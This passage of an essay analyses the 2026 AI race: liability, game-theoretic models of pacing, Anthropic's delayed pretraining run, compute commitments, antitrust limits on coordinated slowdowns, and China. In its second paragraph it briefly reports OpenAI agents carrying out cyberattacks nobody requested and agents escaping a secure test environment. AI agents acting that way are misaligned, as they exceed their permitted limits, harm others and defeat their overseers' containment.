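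Liability has a limit, because nobody can collect damages after a disaster that destroys the courts or the company. Tan replies that the same failures also cause smaller accidents, and the threat of paying for those still makes a company careful beforehand. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Amodei also supports a weaker form of liability than Tan does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a company that took reasonable care would pay nothing even if it caused a disaster.

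Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The events of 2026 only partly support this. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down, one of which was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. Incidents can evidently interrupt training, though no leading lab has left the race because of one.

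### Pauses that can be reversed

A real lab can slow down without stopping, or stop and start again later. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) lets both firms choose any speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances at its own constant pace, slower than the firms can go. The risk depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, so it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

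The firms can avoid all risk by advancing only as fast as safety research does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 25% a year, and safety research can keep up with half of full speed. Pacing costs the firms half that growth, or 12.5 percentage points a year, so both are better off pacing if racing carries a constant disaster rate above 12.5% a year. If safety research can keep up with 80% of full speed, that threshold falls to 5%. Investment in safety research therefore reduces the profit growth that firms give up by pacing.

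Each firm must also be unwilling to break away. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high. At levels in between, either pattern can persist, so firms with the same technology and the same risks may race simply because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even safety research that advances almost as fast as the firms do doesn't rule out a race.

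If one firm breaks an agreement to go slowly, the others can start racing again, and this threat helps to sustain the agreement. Secrecy weakens the threat because a lab that hides a new model until release can build a larger lead before anyone responds. More openness about unreleased models therefore helps rivals spot a firm that is speeding up. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, faster news of a stop could break an agreement to stop for good, because firms may be tempted to wait until they see a rival stop.

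Tan differs from the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh mainly on whether one company's restraint can change what another does. For the AI industry in 2026, it seems more realistic to assume that it can, because labs watch each other closely and a lab in second place still earns billions. Tan's assumptions would fit better late in the race, if companies believed that a lead of a few months would decide everything.

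None of these models deals much with data centers. Tan models the deployment of human-level AI, and Fudenberg and Koh model development, which they assume costs firms nothing. In any of these models, companies could slow their research and still buy more machines.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But four months later, on November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

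According to the passage on the delay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require stronger security and alignment than it had at the time. It moved the start of the training run from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

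Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic's research didn't stop. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because a lab that releases its next model six weeks late could lose sales to a competitor even if its researchers make nearly normal progress.

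The 14-day rule could matter more. If it applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures model, so its similar result isn't independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous AI system, which would be only slightly worse.

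In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two for safety research. If waiting 60 days gains 126 days, gaining a year would require waiting nearly six months.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were volatile, so the rise may have had other causes, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders insist on racing whatever the consequences.

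### Why a pause in training isn't a pause in investment

Anthropic's contracts required it to keep paying for compute during the delay. The payments described earlier average about $8 billion every six weeks, and it could avoid very little of that. Its total commitments rose by $5.5 billion between November 2 and November 10, so it doesn't seem to have frozen new orders. We won't know whether the delay led it to postpone any until it publishes its accounts for the period.

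Anthropic also had other uses for the machines. A commenter named Archimedes wondered whether it had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its compute for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter answered that announcing a sham pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Even if the pause is real, Anthropic could use some of the freed machines to serve paying customers, since it was short of compute in the third quarter.

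A permanent halt, by contrast, would shrink the demand that hyperscalers are building for, because labs that could never train larger models would have far less reason to buy so much compute. By Kahn and Zinner's figures, given earlier, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of the rest presumably went to research and training.

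A temporary pause in AI research could encourage companies to keep investing unless it also limited compute. A company that expects the race to resume wants to be ready, and a long pause would give it time to build. It also needs the machines if it wants to be able to threaten to start racing again. The AI Futures Project favors a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. A cap would reduce the reason to buy machines much more directly than a pause would, but companies could still expand to serve customers.

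### What competition law allows

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. When Amodei published his first essay on September 12, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said they agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their AI services more slowly than competition would require. The subscribers have an economic point, because in the earlier example of four rivals, customers gained more from competition than the companies lost.

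Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. On their view, the law permits a lab to stop first and hope that others follow, but forbids it to set a common date with its rivals. In the table on trust, a common date was the only form of restraint that worked when detection was slow. Labs that wanted to stay within the law, as the plaintiffs read it, would therefore need detection fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

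Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

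Independent experts are also wary of an exemption, though not of all cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of competition lawyers and scholars, and almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. Several wanted the agencies to tell companies in advance whether a particular plan was legal. One pointed out that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* may prevent courts from accepting safety as a justification for reducing competition. In that 1978 case, engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public.

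Shared testing standards would therefore be easier to defend than a joint slowdown. An agreement to build fewer data centers would probably be even harder to defend, because it would directly limit what the companies could sell. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same limits on every lab, as Amodei now proposes, because the companies would be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves. In September, however, President Trump rejected calls for regulation.

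### China

American companies that agreed to slow down would still have Chinese competitors. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while limiting its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz summarizes his answer to the objection that China would catch up by saying that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down.

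If American labs with a lead of six to 12 months stopped completely, Chinese labs would take longer than that to catch up, because they would have less to copy. By the formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*, catching up would take one to two years if Chinese labs had been getting 80% of their progress from the leader, and about eight to 17 months if they had been getting half. This is close to the year or two Amodei hoped to gain, but American labs would use up their whole lead to get it.

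Lifland thinks it isn't nearly enough. Making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. American labs would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and they would go as slowly as they could without losing.

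Governments face the same problems of detection and trust as companies, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may apply to governments too. The United States and China have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither can use it to check whether the other has stopped training. An agreement would need inspectors or some technical way to monitor data centers. The technical tools don't yet exist, so the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to help develop them.
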